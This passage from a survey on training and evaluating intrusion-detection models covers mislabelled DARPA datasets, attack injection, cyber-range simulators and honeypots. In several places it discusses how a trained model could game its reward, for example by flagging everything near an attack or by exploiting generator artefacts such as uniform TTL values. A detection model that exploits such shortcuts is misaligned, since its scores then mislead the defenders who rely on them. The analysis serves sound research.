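| E5-CLEARSCOPE | 51 | 1,020 | 8,636 | 48,488 |

On E5-CADETS, the batch rule labels 23% of the 3.1 million test nodes as malicious, while hand labeling marks about one in 25,000. Bilot and Pasquier argue that researchers tuned their detectors to score well under such broad rules, and the detectors ended up producing alerts with tens of thousands of nodes for an analyst to search. Training a model with rewards based on these labels would likewise encourage it to flag everything near an attack.

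The hand-made labels had gaps too. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked them against DARPA's reports and REAPr before training their own detector, ProvFusion. Several documented attacks had no labels, including a phishing e-mail with a malicious attachment. The researchers searched the logs for matching times, file names, commands and causal links, and reviewed each other's findings. They confirmed 21 more malicious nodes, with 11 in E3-THEIA, eight in E3-CLEARSCOPE and two in E5-CLEARSCOPE.

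The 21 nodes make up only about 4% of the malicious nodes now known in the six datasets, but they are concentrated in particular attacks. A model trained on the earlier labels would lose reward every time it flagged part of the phishing attack, even though its average reward would look good. If the 21 nodes were spread evenly, they would barely slow training.

Yang, Xu and colleagues added nodes and removed none, so any benign nodes that Jiang and colleagues had marked as malicious are still marked that way. They also support the new labels by noting that several detectors flagged many of the added nodes. This is weak evidence, since these detectors flag whatever is unusual. The matches with DARPA's reports are much stronger evidence.

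### The same alarms scored with different labels

Better labels can greatly change a detector's score without any change in the detector. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) measured this in *Where the Numbers Come From* by keeping each detector's alarms fixed and changing only the labels or the way of counting. On E3-CADETS, the alarms of the detector MAGIC had a precision of 94.4% under the broad neighbourhood labels of ThreaTrace, an earlier detector, but below 0.1% under the hand-made Orthrus labels. Much of the drop comes from the base rate, because the Orthrus labels mark far fewer nodes as malicious.

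ThreaTrace itself raised 994 alarms on these data. Its developers had counted a malicious node as found if an alarm fell within two steps of it, and had ignored false alarms that close to a malicious node. Moon and colleagues compared this neighbourhood credit with a strict count, in which an alarm is right only if the flagged node itself has the label:

| Labels | Strict count | With neighbourhood credit |
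|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

The top right figure, 93.8%, has a denominator almost 14 times the number of alarms, so it is not a precision. An analyst who investigated all 994 alarms would have found seven nodes on ThreaTrace's own list. Switching to the Orthrus labels raises the strict figure slightly and cuts the 93.8% to 3.7%. Two research groups that agreed on labels could still publish scores that mean different things if they calculated them differently.

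Moon and colleagues do not try to settle which list is correct. Majorczyk and colleagues labelled the OpTC data without relying on the labels supplied with the detector Flash, and found some grounds for confidence. On one machine, Flash's precision rose from 14% with the supplied labels to 99% with theirs, while its recall fell from 85% to 25%. Labels from a separate pair of researchers gave almost the same result, with 98% precision and 23% recall. But for another detector on another machine, precision was 46% with that pair's labels and 14% with Majorczyk and colleagues' labels.

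In the published code of four detectors, Moon and colleagues found that test labels also helped choose which version of the trained model, or which threshold, to report. They retested two of these detectors on two datasets using attack detection precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. Reporting the final version of each model instead of the best-scoring one lowered the average by 0.16 to 0.33. On E3-THEIA, for example, Velox fell from 0.76 to 0.42. A company that chose among trained models by their scores on a small set of staged attacks would overestimate the chosen model's performance in the same way.

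### How staged attacks differ from real ones

Even perfect labels would leave a realism gap, the difference between staged data and real attacks in real networks. Part of this gap comes from the choice of techniques. A team can emulate only what somebody has described, and ATT&CK's descriptions come from intrusions that somebody caught. Emulation can therefore correct only part of the survivorship bias in caught intrusions. If defenders have caught a quiet technique only four times, a team can run it 400 times with variations, but a technique that nobody has ever caught will still be missing from the data.

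Staged attacks are also short. OpTC's three attacks took place within three days, and each of Cai and colleagues' chains ran once in a brief session. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, kept access to some networks for at least five years. The short recordings contain no examples from which a model could learn to connect a login in March with a file copied in November.

Red teams often make little effort to hide. Guerra and colleagues built a simple detector that lists the names and locations of all programs seen during training and flags anything new. On four of DARPA's E3 datasets, it matched or beat the machine-learning detectors on important measures. The exception was THEIA, which has the most detailed records. There, a more complex model they built found more of the malicious processes and ranked them better than the other trained detectors did. The simple detector can easily spot a program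 called Elevate that has never run before, but the hacking group Volt Typhoon used commands built into Windows, whose names would already be on the list.

Emulated attacks can contain clues that they were staged. Atomic Red Team's copy of the password file has the ATT&CK number "T1003" in its name, so a model could earn its reward by searching for such numbers. Changing the file name is easy, but other clues, such as the recording schedule or the address of the attacking machine, are harder to notice.

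Normal activity in these datasets is also too simple. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on DARPA's data and two other collections. They looked for background activity that repeats at predictable intervals, and for attack behaviour that never appears in the benign training data. This artificial background made detectors look much better at avoiding false alarms, and attacks that stood out in this way made them look better at finding malicious activity.

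*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared DARPA's E3 data with telemetry from customers of two commercial security services. For each process, it measured the share of records showing behaviour absent from the earlier data. In E3, this share was below 20% for more than 96% of processes. On a real customer's machine, it was below 20% for only about 65% of processes, and for about one process in five, every record showed new behaviour. An anomaly detector that learned normal behaviour from E3 would therefore have far more to flag on the real machine.

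They then tested five detectors on two real attacks, one that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer and one that stole information. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The detectors averaged 61% on the first attack and 57% on the second, with individual detectors ranging from 39% to 94%. On machines whose normal activity changed often, three detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of benign items.

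These results don't cleanly separate real from staged attacks. Xiao and colleagues also staged two attacks on isolated test machines. The five detectors averaged 87% on the Windows attack but only 51% on the Linux one, worse than on either real attack. The researchers suggest this was because the Linux attacker did very little after installing a backdoor and the training data from that machine was too uniform. A quiet staged attack can therefore be as hard to detect as a real one. The real attacks were also not a representative sample, because the researchers found them by investigating alerts from a rule-based detector, and attacks that trigger no rule could be even harder to detect.

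### Testing whether a technique is visible at all

Even an unrealistic emulation can show whether a technique leaves any trace in the telemetry. If a team reads /etc/shadow and no record appears, a real attacker could do the same, and no detector relying on that telemetry could catch it. If a record does appear, a different command or a changed setting might still leave no trace.

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations apply this idea to commercial security products. MITRE emulates the published methods of particular attacker groups, step by step, in a laboratory where vendors have installed their products. For each step, it reports whether the product showed nothing, showed the activity, or raised an alert that explained it, but it does not rank the products. Because MITRE carried out the steps itself, it also knows which ones a product missed. The results measure how much of one known attack a product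 makes visible, not its recall on real intrusions. They are also a poor guide to how many false alarms a product would raise in a busy company, although MITRE began including harmless activity in 2024 to test for them.

A single recall figure can hide large gaps between techniques. Suppose a staged dataset has 910 records of port scanning and ten records for each of nine other techniques. A detector that finds only the scanning has a recall of 91%, yet it misses nine techniques out of ten. Cai and colleagues propose counting techniques instead:

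coverage = (number of techniques with precision ≥ τ_P and recall ≥ τ_R) / (number of techniques tested)

The thresholds τ_P and τ_R are the lowest precision and recall a defender will accept for each technique. In the example, coverage is at most 10%. Cai and colleagues have not yet reported coverage for any detector. Calculating coverage requires a technique label on each malicious item, and staged attacks can supply these labels directly from their scripts.

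Before training starts, the team can run each attack technique once, check which steps left records in the telemetry, and remove the rest from the answer key. If the audit system was not set to record file reads, for example, a theft of passwords from a file will be in the attacker's log but not in the telemetry. A model that reports the theft anyway has guessed, and rewarding it would encourage more guessing.

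## Attacks injected into benign data and simulated networks

Staging attacks on real machines is slow, and the ordinary activity around them usually comes from scripts. Attack injection, which inserts the records of an attack into a recording of benign activity, takes less work. The background can come from a real company, and one recorded attack can be reused hundreds of times. A simulator generates everything, including the users and the network. Both methods produce labels with almost no effort, but a model trained on the data may learn to recognise the software that produced the attacks instead of the attacks themselves.

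### Inserting a port scan into a day of traffic

*On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes ID2T, a free tool that injects attacks into recorded network traffic. For example, a company could use ID2T to add a port scan to a day of its recorded traffic. In a port scan, an attacker tries many of a machine's ports (the numbered entry points for its services) to see which are open.

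ID2T first collects statistics on the recording, such as how many packets each machine sent and which ports it used. The user chooses an attacker, a victim and a time. ID2T then generates scan packets to 1,000 commonly open ports, gives them header values typical of the recording, and slows the scan when the network is busy, as a real scanning tool does. It merges the new packets into the recording by timestamp and writes a label file with the attack's name, start and end. Labelling everything between those two times as an attack would repeat the errors of the time-window rule for staged attacks, so the label should also depend on the attacker's address.

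Some attacks depend on their exact content. ID2T injects EternalBlue, an exploit against Windows file sharing, by replaying packets from a real hacking tool. It keeps the malicious content and changes the addresses and other header fields to match the recording.

The rest of the network doesn't react to an injected attack. A real flood would slow down other people's connections, but in the merged recording those connections are unchanged. Garcia Cordero and colleagues consider this acceptable for scans and most exploits, which barely disturb a network, but less acceptable for floods and botnets.

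Injecting the accountant's stolen login would take more work, because a real one leaves records in several places. The injected VPN login needs a matching Windows event 4624 and records of whatever the attacker opened afterwards. If one of these is missing, a model can learn to detect the missing record.

### Learning the generator instead of the attack

Artefacts are traces that the generating software leaves in the data. A well-known artefact involves the TTL, a number in each packet that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at every router. In a dataset that DARPA funded in 1999, the attack packets shared TTL values that the background did not use. Garcia Cordero and colleagues recount that Mahoney and colleagues could detect 33 of the attacks because of this. Another injection tool put the same delay between all the reply packets of a scan. Data can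 also be too clean, since real networks always produce some damaged and repeated packets.

If every injected attack has a TTL of 200 and no benign packet does, a model that flags only this value earns full reward on every injected attack but misses every real attack with an ordinary TTL. GRPO won't correct this, because once every attempt at a prompt uses the shortcut, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. The model would also get a perfect score on a test set made with the same tool.

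ID2T includes tests for such problems. One measures the entropy of a header field:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of packets with each value. A field that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with eight equally common values has an entropy of 3 bits. If a field varies much less than in recordings of similar real networks, something may be wrong with the data. In the DARPA data, this was true of window size, a setting that limits how much data a sender may have in transit.

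These tests only cover fields that somebody thought to measure. The trainer can also use the same tool to inject harmless activity, such as a scan by the company's own security testers. The tool's artefacts then appear under both labels and no longer help the model tell attacks from harmless activity.

### Real attacks in the benign background

ID2T labels only the attacks it injects. If the company's recording already contains an intruder, their activity stays labelled "benign". Garcia Cordero and colleagues therefore list labelled attacks and ground truth as separate requirements for a dataset.

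The harm depends on which attacks go undetected in the recording. Suppose it contains ten undetected password-guessing attacks and the trainer injects 90 more of the same kind. Then 10% of these attacks have the wrong label, so Rad and colleagues' J is 0.8 and training still works. But if the undetected intruders log in with valid passwords and the trainer injects nothing similar, every example of that technique has the wrong label and J is −1.

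Screening the recording for attacks beforehand helps, but it has drawbacks. Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021) needed attack-free traffic from an internet provider and a university to compare real and synthetic traffic in *Benchmarking the Benchmark*. They asked the network staff for records of known attacks, ran their own anomaly detectors on the rest, and discussed each anomaly with the administrators before selecting 24 hours of traffic from each network. An attack that neither the staff nor the detectors noticed would pass this screening. If the screening also removes unusual but harmless traffic, a detector tested on what remains will raise fewer false alarms than it would in use.

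### From the DARPA data to CIC-IDS2017

The 1999 data came from the second of two evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA. For the first, in 1998, the laboratory built a test network that imitated the traffic between a military base and the internet, using software to simulate hundreds of users. It published seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks and two weeks without labels. The 1999 evaluation added Windows machines and more kinds of attack.

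The laboratory generated both the background traffic and the attacks, because real traffic was private and real intrusions were sensitive. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that outsiders could not tell how realistic the result was. The laboratory had said the background resembled traffic from several Air Force bases, but the only similarity it specified was in the words and word pairs of e-mails. McHugh warned that developers who tuned their systems to this data might form wrong expectations about both detections and false alarms. He also quoted an early speech recognition researcher who had found that changing the test collection usually changed the outcome of a comparison.

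Researchers used the data heavily anyway. The 1998 traffic became about seven million connection records, known as KDD 99, for a competition in 1999. More than 75% of these records later turned out to be duplicates, according to Garcia Cordero and colleagues.

CIC-IDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network, was meant to be more realistic. Zaro's experiments with missing attack families used a corrected version of it. The original has several kinds of error:

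- **The attacks.** *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) notes that the creators implemented one of the denial-of-service attacks, DoS Hulk, incorrectly.
- **The flows.** The tool that summarised packets into connections had a timing flaw that made it end some connections at the wrong point, as *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) explains. It also miscalculated some features and misidentified protocols.
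- **The labels.** Some were simply wrong. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes a 2021 correction that revised more than 20% of the traffic data, and a 2022 one that fixed mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic that the first had missed.

Even in 2026, Zaro removed further duplicates from the corrected data, along with identical flows that had conflicting labels.

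Even when the labels are correct, the benign traffic in a dataset may be unrealistic. Layeghy and colleagues compared the benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017 and two other synthetic datasets with traffic from two real networks, using nine features such as connection length and packet size. The two real networks resembled each other on most features, although one served businesses and the other a university faculty. The synthetic datasets also resembled each other, but they differed greatly from the real networks. The researchers did not test whether detectors trained on one group failed on the other, but a detector that learned to recognize benign traffic from CIC-IDS2017 would encounter quite different traffic in practice.

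Attacks are also far too common in these datasets. They make up 28% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 and 96% in TON-IoT, so a model that labeled every flow in TON-IoT an attack would be right 96% of the time. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, cites evidence that many recorded denial-of-service attacks either would not have disrupted their targets or relied on unrealistic server settings.

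### Attacks injected into a SOC's traffic

Injected attacks can test people as well as software. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) borrows the idea from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, whose physicists also look for rare events without knowing how many there are. The tool assembles recorded attack steps into a complete attack, inserts it into the traffic that a SOC monitors, and compares the analysts' reports with the attack that was injected.

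The researchers tested it on 124 students in 63 groups, using two isolated copies of a real university SOC. Both copies replayed traffic from the university's working hours with two injected attacks. One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and set off many alerts, while the other exploited a flaw in the mail server Exim and set off only one. The first copy used the default detection rules. In the second, the researchers turned off 2,753 rules for things like chat programs, which the university permits. The students had 50 minutes.

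| | Default rules | Fewer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Found at least one attack | 18 | 22 |
| Found the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Found the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Found both | 1 | 7 |

Removing irrelevant alerts clearly helped with the attack that had only one alert. The difference in how often students found at least one attack could easily be chance. The students were also not professional analysts, and they knew at least one attack was coming.

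The students submitted 162 reports, of which only 48 concerned an injected attack. The researchers had checked the most serious alerts in the background data and found no sign of a real attack, though they could not rule one out. A training reward based on the injected attacks would treat the other 114 reports as mistakes, including any that correctly identified a real attack. The scoring of the students' reports, however, did not penalise wrong ones, and it counted an attack as found if a report named the attacker's and victim's addresses. A model trained with that rule would learn to report every suspicious pair of addresses it could.

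### Rewards read from a simulator

A cyber range is an isolated network for practising attack and defence. People or programs attack real or virtual machines there, and the organisers know where the attackers are on the network. Garcia Cordero and colleagues describe a dataset from a 2009 defence exercise whose labels came from this knowledge. Real people produced the traffic, but the exercise was short and nearly half the traffic was malicious.

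Ranges are too slow for reinforcement learning that needs millions of attempts, so researchers often use simulators. CybORG is one of the most common. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes its simulated network as always being in one of a finite number of states, with each action working only under certain conditions and changing the state. An attacker program and a defender program act in steps, and each sees only part of the network.

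The reward comes from the true state, so an undetected break-in lowers the defender's score even if the defender never finds out. A company's own labels can't do this. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the penalties per step:

| Event | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to an ordinary machine | −0.1 |
| Attacker has administrator access to a server | −1 |
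| Attacker disrupts the main operational server | −10 |
| Defender restores a machine to its original state | −1 |

These numbers determine what the defender learns. The penalty for restoring an ordinary machine equals the penalty for leaving the attacker on it for ten steps, so restoring improves the score only if the attacker would otherwise stay longer or move on to something more valuable. Designers can disagree even about whether to reward or penalize an action. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used another simulator, Cyberwheel, in which human experts had set the reward for placing a decoy at −20. When the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for a more "proactive" defender, it changed the reward to +20.

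*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the reward can also miss a compromise within a step, because an attacker may take over a machine and lose it again before the simulator calculates the reward. The paper proposes scoring each step by the number of machines compromised during it or at its end, whichever is larger. Defenders trained with simple rewards often did better on this score than those trained with detailed tables of penalties. In Yawning Titan, a small simulator, the best defenders learned from a reward of +1 when no machine was compromised, −1 when all were, and 0 otherwise.

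Other losses do not affect the reward. *CyGym* (2025) rewards the defender for each piece of work that the network completes, so a spy who copies files without interrupting work would leave the reward unchanged.

The larger problem for training a detector, though, is that these simulators simplify what the defender sees. In CAGE 2, a CybORG scenario that researchers still use widely, each of 13 machines appears as four bits that summarise its state and any attacker activity. The defender learns when to restore a machine or place a decoy, but it never works from raw telemetry. Cyberwheel simplifies detection even more. Its detector raises an alert only when the attacker acts on a decoy, so there are no false alerts. Neither simulator would give a model practice at telling the accountant's privacy tool from a stolen password.

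CybORG's developers used virtual machines in Amazon's cloud to confirm that actions had the same effects there as in the simulator, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). This tests the mechanics of the network but provides little evidence about whether the people in it behave realistically.

### A simulated company with 35 kinds of log

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulator that produces logs. It imitates a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, with 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 166 servers. The company generates about 415,000 events a day in 35 log sources, including logins, program starts, database queries and approvals of sensitive changes. Shared identifiers connect the logs, so a detector can follow a person from a laptop to a server.

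The simulator injects 26 types of attack and labels every event that belongs to one. These are four of them:

| Attack type | What happens | Where it leaves events |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel | An account is active in Zurich and, 40 minutes later, in São Paulo | Three identity logs |
| Beaconing | A laptop contacts an outside server about every 80 seconds | Two network logs |
| Fast approval | Someone approves a sensitive request within seconds, and a production job then changes | Approval and server-control logs |
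| Unverified build | A server runs a program made from code that nobody reviewed | Five logs, from software building to system calls |

Canale also adds and labels harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as nightly backups, emergency repairs and newly installed software, so every false alarm has a known cause. It can also add something to a simulated world without changing the original events, so researchers can measure the effect of that one difference. The labels are detailed enough to serve as a training reward, and Canale used them to train triage models.

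Canale compared the logs with public data to see how realistic they were. For the log of server tasks, the reference was a 2011 record from one of Google's own clusters, and the measure was total variation distance:

TV = ½ · Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares of tasks in the simulator and in the record that ended in a particular way, such as finishing or failing. The distance was 0.036, so for any group of endings the two shares differ by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is a close match, but Canale had first adjusted the simulator to fit the record, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

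The simulated people are less convincing. Their daily rhythm was closest to that of web requests in CERT r4.2, which is itself a synthetic dataset about the staff of an invented company. The number of machines they used in a day agreed almost perfectly with CERT and hardly at all with the real logins from Los Alamos. Canale attributes the mismatch to automated accounts in the Los Alamos data.

Everyone in the simulated company is also about equally busy. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all people are equally active and approaches 1 when one person does everything, was 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. Anyone who does something unusual therefore stands out. Canale repeated the comparison of detection methods with a more varied population and their ranking held, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

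A shortcut audit then looked for artefacts. Canale trained simple classifiers to separate attack events from benign ones, each using only one kind of information, and measured AUC, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as event numbers | 0.50 |
| Which fields an event has | 0.61 |
| Timing | 0.63 |
| Content of the fields | 0.72 |

Identifiers did not reveal the attacks, and the other two scores that don't depend on content are low. Some of the timing signal is legitimate, since one attack type consists of using production tools at night. The audit makes a crude shortcut unlikely but doesn't rule out a subtle one, because an average over 26 attack types can hide an obvious artefact in one of them, and a language model could combine clues that a simple classifier can't.

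### From the simulator to real logins

Canale ran eleven families of detection methods on the simulated logs and measured the share of attacks each could find with at most ten false alarms a day. Signatures found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day, and none within the limit. The best method found 71% within it by combining weak signals about connected people, machines and services. Each account or machine has a risk r between 0 and 1, which a new signal of weight w raises to

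1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, past the alert threshold of 0.7. To limit false alarms, a signal's weight falls with the number of times a day its rule fires. In one version,

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's original score and f is the number of firings a day.

Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after finalizing the detection rules. The best method's recall fell from 97% to 30% on these ten. Some of them were probably just harder to detect, because three involve copying large amounts of data in ways that appear in only one log. A new rule that tracked normal volumes by the hour later found 29 of 39 such attacks.

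Canale then tested the methods on real logs of 1.05 billion login events from Los Alamos. After a week of learning, the methods had 169 red-team cases to find. Detectors that flag new behaviour found 37% of the cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. The methods that combine signals raised about three alerts a day and found none of the cases. Within the limit of ten false alarms, only one alert in the whole test was right. It came from a version with an extra signal from a neural network, and the alert's evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

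The weighting formula explains much of this failure. People at Los Alamos constantly log in to machines they have never used, and so did the red team. If a rule fires 32,000 times a day and its signals have a score of 0.9, each signal has a weight of 0.9 / 3,201, or about 0.0003. An account would need roughly 4,300 such signals in quick succession to reach the alert threshold. In the simulated company, a second log could have supplied stronger evidence, but the Los Alamos test had only logins and no list of who owned which machine.

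The result therefore doesn't show that the methods would fail in a real company with 35 connected logs. Nor does anything in the test show that they would succeed. The other datasets that Canale tried don't settle it:

| Data | Normal activity | Kinds of log | Best recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale's simulator | Generated | 35 | 71% |
| CERT r4.2 | Generated | 5 | 53% |
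| DARPA's E3-CADETS | Scripts on a real machine | 1 | 0% |
| Los Alamos logins | Real users | 1 | 11%, from one alert |

The methods did well on the generated data and badly on the rest. This could be because the data was generated or because it included more types of logs.

The size of the network also matters. Los Alamos recorded about 18 million logins a day, 44 times as many events as the simulated company. A limit of ten false alarms a day therefore requires a false positive rate 44 times lower at Los Alamos, which is the problem Axelsson described. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one of the better methods found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

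Canale also acknowledges that attacks are much too common in the simulator. The 200 employees face about 35 a day, while the much larger supercomputing centre in Illinois had 11 successful attacks in more than four years. With 71% of attacks detected, an analyst would see about 25 real intrusions and ten false alarms a day. With one attack a month and the same error rates, the analyst would see more than 400 false alarms for each intrusion found.

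The simulator could help separate these explanations. Missing logs clearly matter, since Canale found that removing the logs of running servers cut one method's recall from 72% to 28%. A run with only the login log, a varied population and 18 million events a day would come much closer to the conditions at Los Alamos. If recall fell to almost nothing there too, missing logs and the volume of data would be enough to explain the result. If the methods still found most of the attacks, the likelier explanation would be that simulated intruders are easier to spot than real people imitating intruders.

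## Honeypots and decoys as labels of malicious activity

Unlike scripts and simulators, which supply labels for staged attacks, a honeypot can supply them for real ones. It is a decoy system or file with no legitimate use, such as a server nobody needs or a password that opens nothing, so any contact with it is suspect.

Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. A decoy raises an alert only when somebody contacts it, which almost never happens in ordinary work, so nobody has to decide whether a login looks unusual.

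### What the label attaches to

| Decoy | Contact | What gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot on the internet | A stranger connects to a fake server | The outside address and its session |
| Decoy host inside the network | An internal machine connects to it | That machine's connection |
| Planted credential | Somebody tries to log in with it | The login attempt and the machine behind it |
| Planted file | An account opens it | The account's current session |

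A label on an external IP address should expire quickly, because the address may belong to a hijacked home router or be reassigned to an innocent customer a week later. Labels on accounts and machines also need limits. If an intruder opens a planted file using an employee's account, the employee may have been using the same account all day, and the employee's own activity is still benign.

If a company plants a different fake password on each machine, a login attempt with one of them points to the machine where the intruder found it. The survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) describes a variation called honeywords, in which a system stores fake passwords alongside each user's real one. Someone who steals and cracks the password file can't tell which of a user's passwords is real, and a login with a fake one reveals the theft.

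### Innocent contacts

Some contacts with decoys are harmless. The company's vulnerability scanner tries every address on the network, including the decoys. Backup software may read every file on a shared drive, and a curious employee may open one called passwords.xlsx. Tracebit's *Honeypots for intrusion detection*, an article from a security vendor, warns that in a large network, events that "should not happen" happen fairly often.

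To avoid false alarms, defenders can keep a list of approved scanners and backup accounts whose contact with decoys raises no alert. Keeping such a list complete is hard, as the supercomputing centre's undocumented scanner showed. An intruder who takes over an approved scanner can also touch every decoy unnoticed. Narrow exceptions reduce this risk. The company might, for example, exempt the backup account only when it reads files from the backup server at the scheduled hour. If a decoy alert seems to come from a curious employee, an analyst can ask that person why they touched it.

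Another option is to put traps where normal users have no reason to look. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2017), in *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, added hidden form fields, fake cookies and unlinked pages to a website that 258 employees of one company used over seven months. No employee set off a trap, and the only four alerts came from one outside address scanning the site for weaknesses. But with only 258 users, the true share who would set off false alarms could still be as high as 1.15% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about 115 people in a company of 10,000 over seven months.

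Decoys open to outsiders attract far more contacts than those that are not. *HoneyDOC* (2024) describes decoys in a Madrid university's network that recorded several hundred contacts a day. When the researchers replayed the traffic through a filter, several contacts a day remained. Such a filter also determines which attacks reach the training data.

### Five intruders out of 50

Suppose a group of companies has 10,000 accounts, and intruders are using 50 of them. Five of the intruders touch a decoy, and so does one curious employee.

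| | Intruder | Employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched a decoy | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Touched none | 45 | 9,949 | 9,994 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, but recall is only 10%. Before anyone checks the decoys, each account has a 0.5% chance of being controlled by an intruder. That chance rises to 83% if the account has touched a decoy, but falls only slightly, to 0.45% (45 of 9,994), if it hasn't.

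If the trainer marks all 9,994 of these accounts "benign", 45 of the 50 intruders will be mislabelled. Rad and colleagues' J is then −0.8 if the 45 behave much like the other five, and −1 for the 45 if they don't. In both cases, the model learns to classify the 45 as benign. It is safer to use decoy contacts as attack labels and leave everything else unlabelled, which requires training methods that work without confirmed benign examples.

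### Professional attackers among decoys

The 10% is invented, but researchers have measured how often attackers touch decoys. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had 150 students and security professionals attack a fake online shop containing 12 traps. In eight hours, 25 contestants exploited at least one real flaw. Sixteen of the 25 also set off a trap, 14 of them before their first success, but the other nine (36%) touched none. The order and payment pages had many of the real flaws but no traps, so better placement might have caught more attackers. However, the contestants had no reason to be stealthy, and real attackers might touch fewer traps.

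In a larger experiment, described in *The Tularosa Study* by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, over 130 red-teamers, all professionals, attacked a simulated company network. Each participant had a separate copy with 50 real machines. About half of the copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network.

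Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants. All 60 who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. The first alert came after 21 minutes on average, or 12 minutes if the researchers had mentioned deception. The researchers think the warned participants went looking for deception.

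Recall reached 100% largely because half the machines were decoys and a single packet to one of them triggered an alert. An attacker who contacts five machines at random on such a network has about a 3% chance of missing every decoy. With 50 decoys among 5,000 machines, the chance would be 95%.

A stricter definition of contact also lowers recall. Only 33 of the 60 participants (55%) tried to log in to a decoy: 22 of the 30 who had no warning and 11 of the 30 who had one. A company that counted only login attempts, to avoid alerts from its own scanner, would have missed nearly half of these attackers.

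Participants also had one day and faced no live defenders, so they had little reason for caution. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier study that followed one three-person team through several attacks. At first the team aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys, which made up 19% of the machines. After the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide, it knew what set off an alert and avoided detection by using slower, older methods and not sending packets.

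### Training on attacks diverted into decoys

Decoys can also record whole attacks for training. *Improving Intrusion Detectors by Crook-sourcing*, a 2019 paper, proposed prolonging attacks on real web servers to learn from them. *Crook-sourced Intrusion Detection as a Service* (Araujo, Ayoade and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach more fully. A normal security patch checks for an attack on a known flaw and rejects the request. A "honey-patch" keeps the check but silently moves the attacker to an isolated copy of the server that still has the flaw. The attack succeeds there, and the system records everything until the session ends. Only attackers reach the copy, so the whole recording gets the label "attack".

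One reason to put the trap inside a real server is that careful attackers may recognise a separate honeypot and leave. Araujo and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary honeypots may learn to recognise only stray scans, accidental connections and attacks on honeypots.

They trained detectors on 1,800 benign examples and up to 1,600 attacks recorded in decoys, then tested them on attacks against unpatched servers. The best detector found 93.6% of scripted attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. When trained without decoy data, the same kind of detector found about 85%, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Ten students then attacked the servers for an average of 45 minutes each. None of the students could tell which servers were honey-patched, and the detector, after further training on decoy recordings, found 99.6% of their attacks.

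The improvement over ordinary training is more convincing than the absolute figures. Each test had at most 3,400 examples, so a false positive rate of 0.01% means less than one false alarm per test. The researchers put precision at about 99% if 1% of activity is malicious. At Axelsson's base rate of 20 in a million, the same error rates would give a precision of about 16%. When attackers disguised their traffic, for example by padding packets, the detection rate fell to between 76% and 83%, and the false positive rate rose to between 1% and 6%.

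A honey-patch also works only against attacks on flaws that somebody has already patched. Kevin Hamlen, one of the researchers, argued in PortSwigger's *Forget crowdsourcing, here's crooksourcing* that even the most skilled attacker "cannot avoid interacting with the trap" because the trap is part of the target. That is true of an attacker who tries to exploit the patched flaw, but an attacker who logs in with the accountant's password never reaches the check.

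### Honeypots for AI agents

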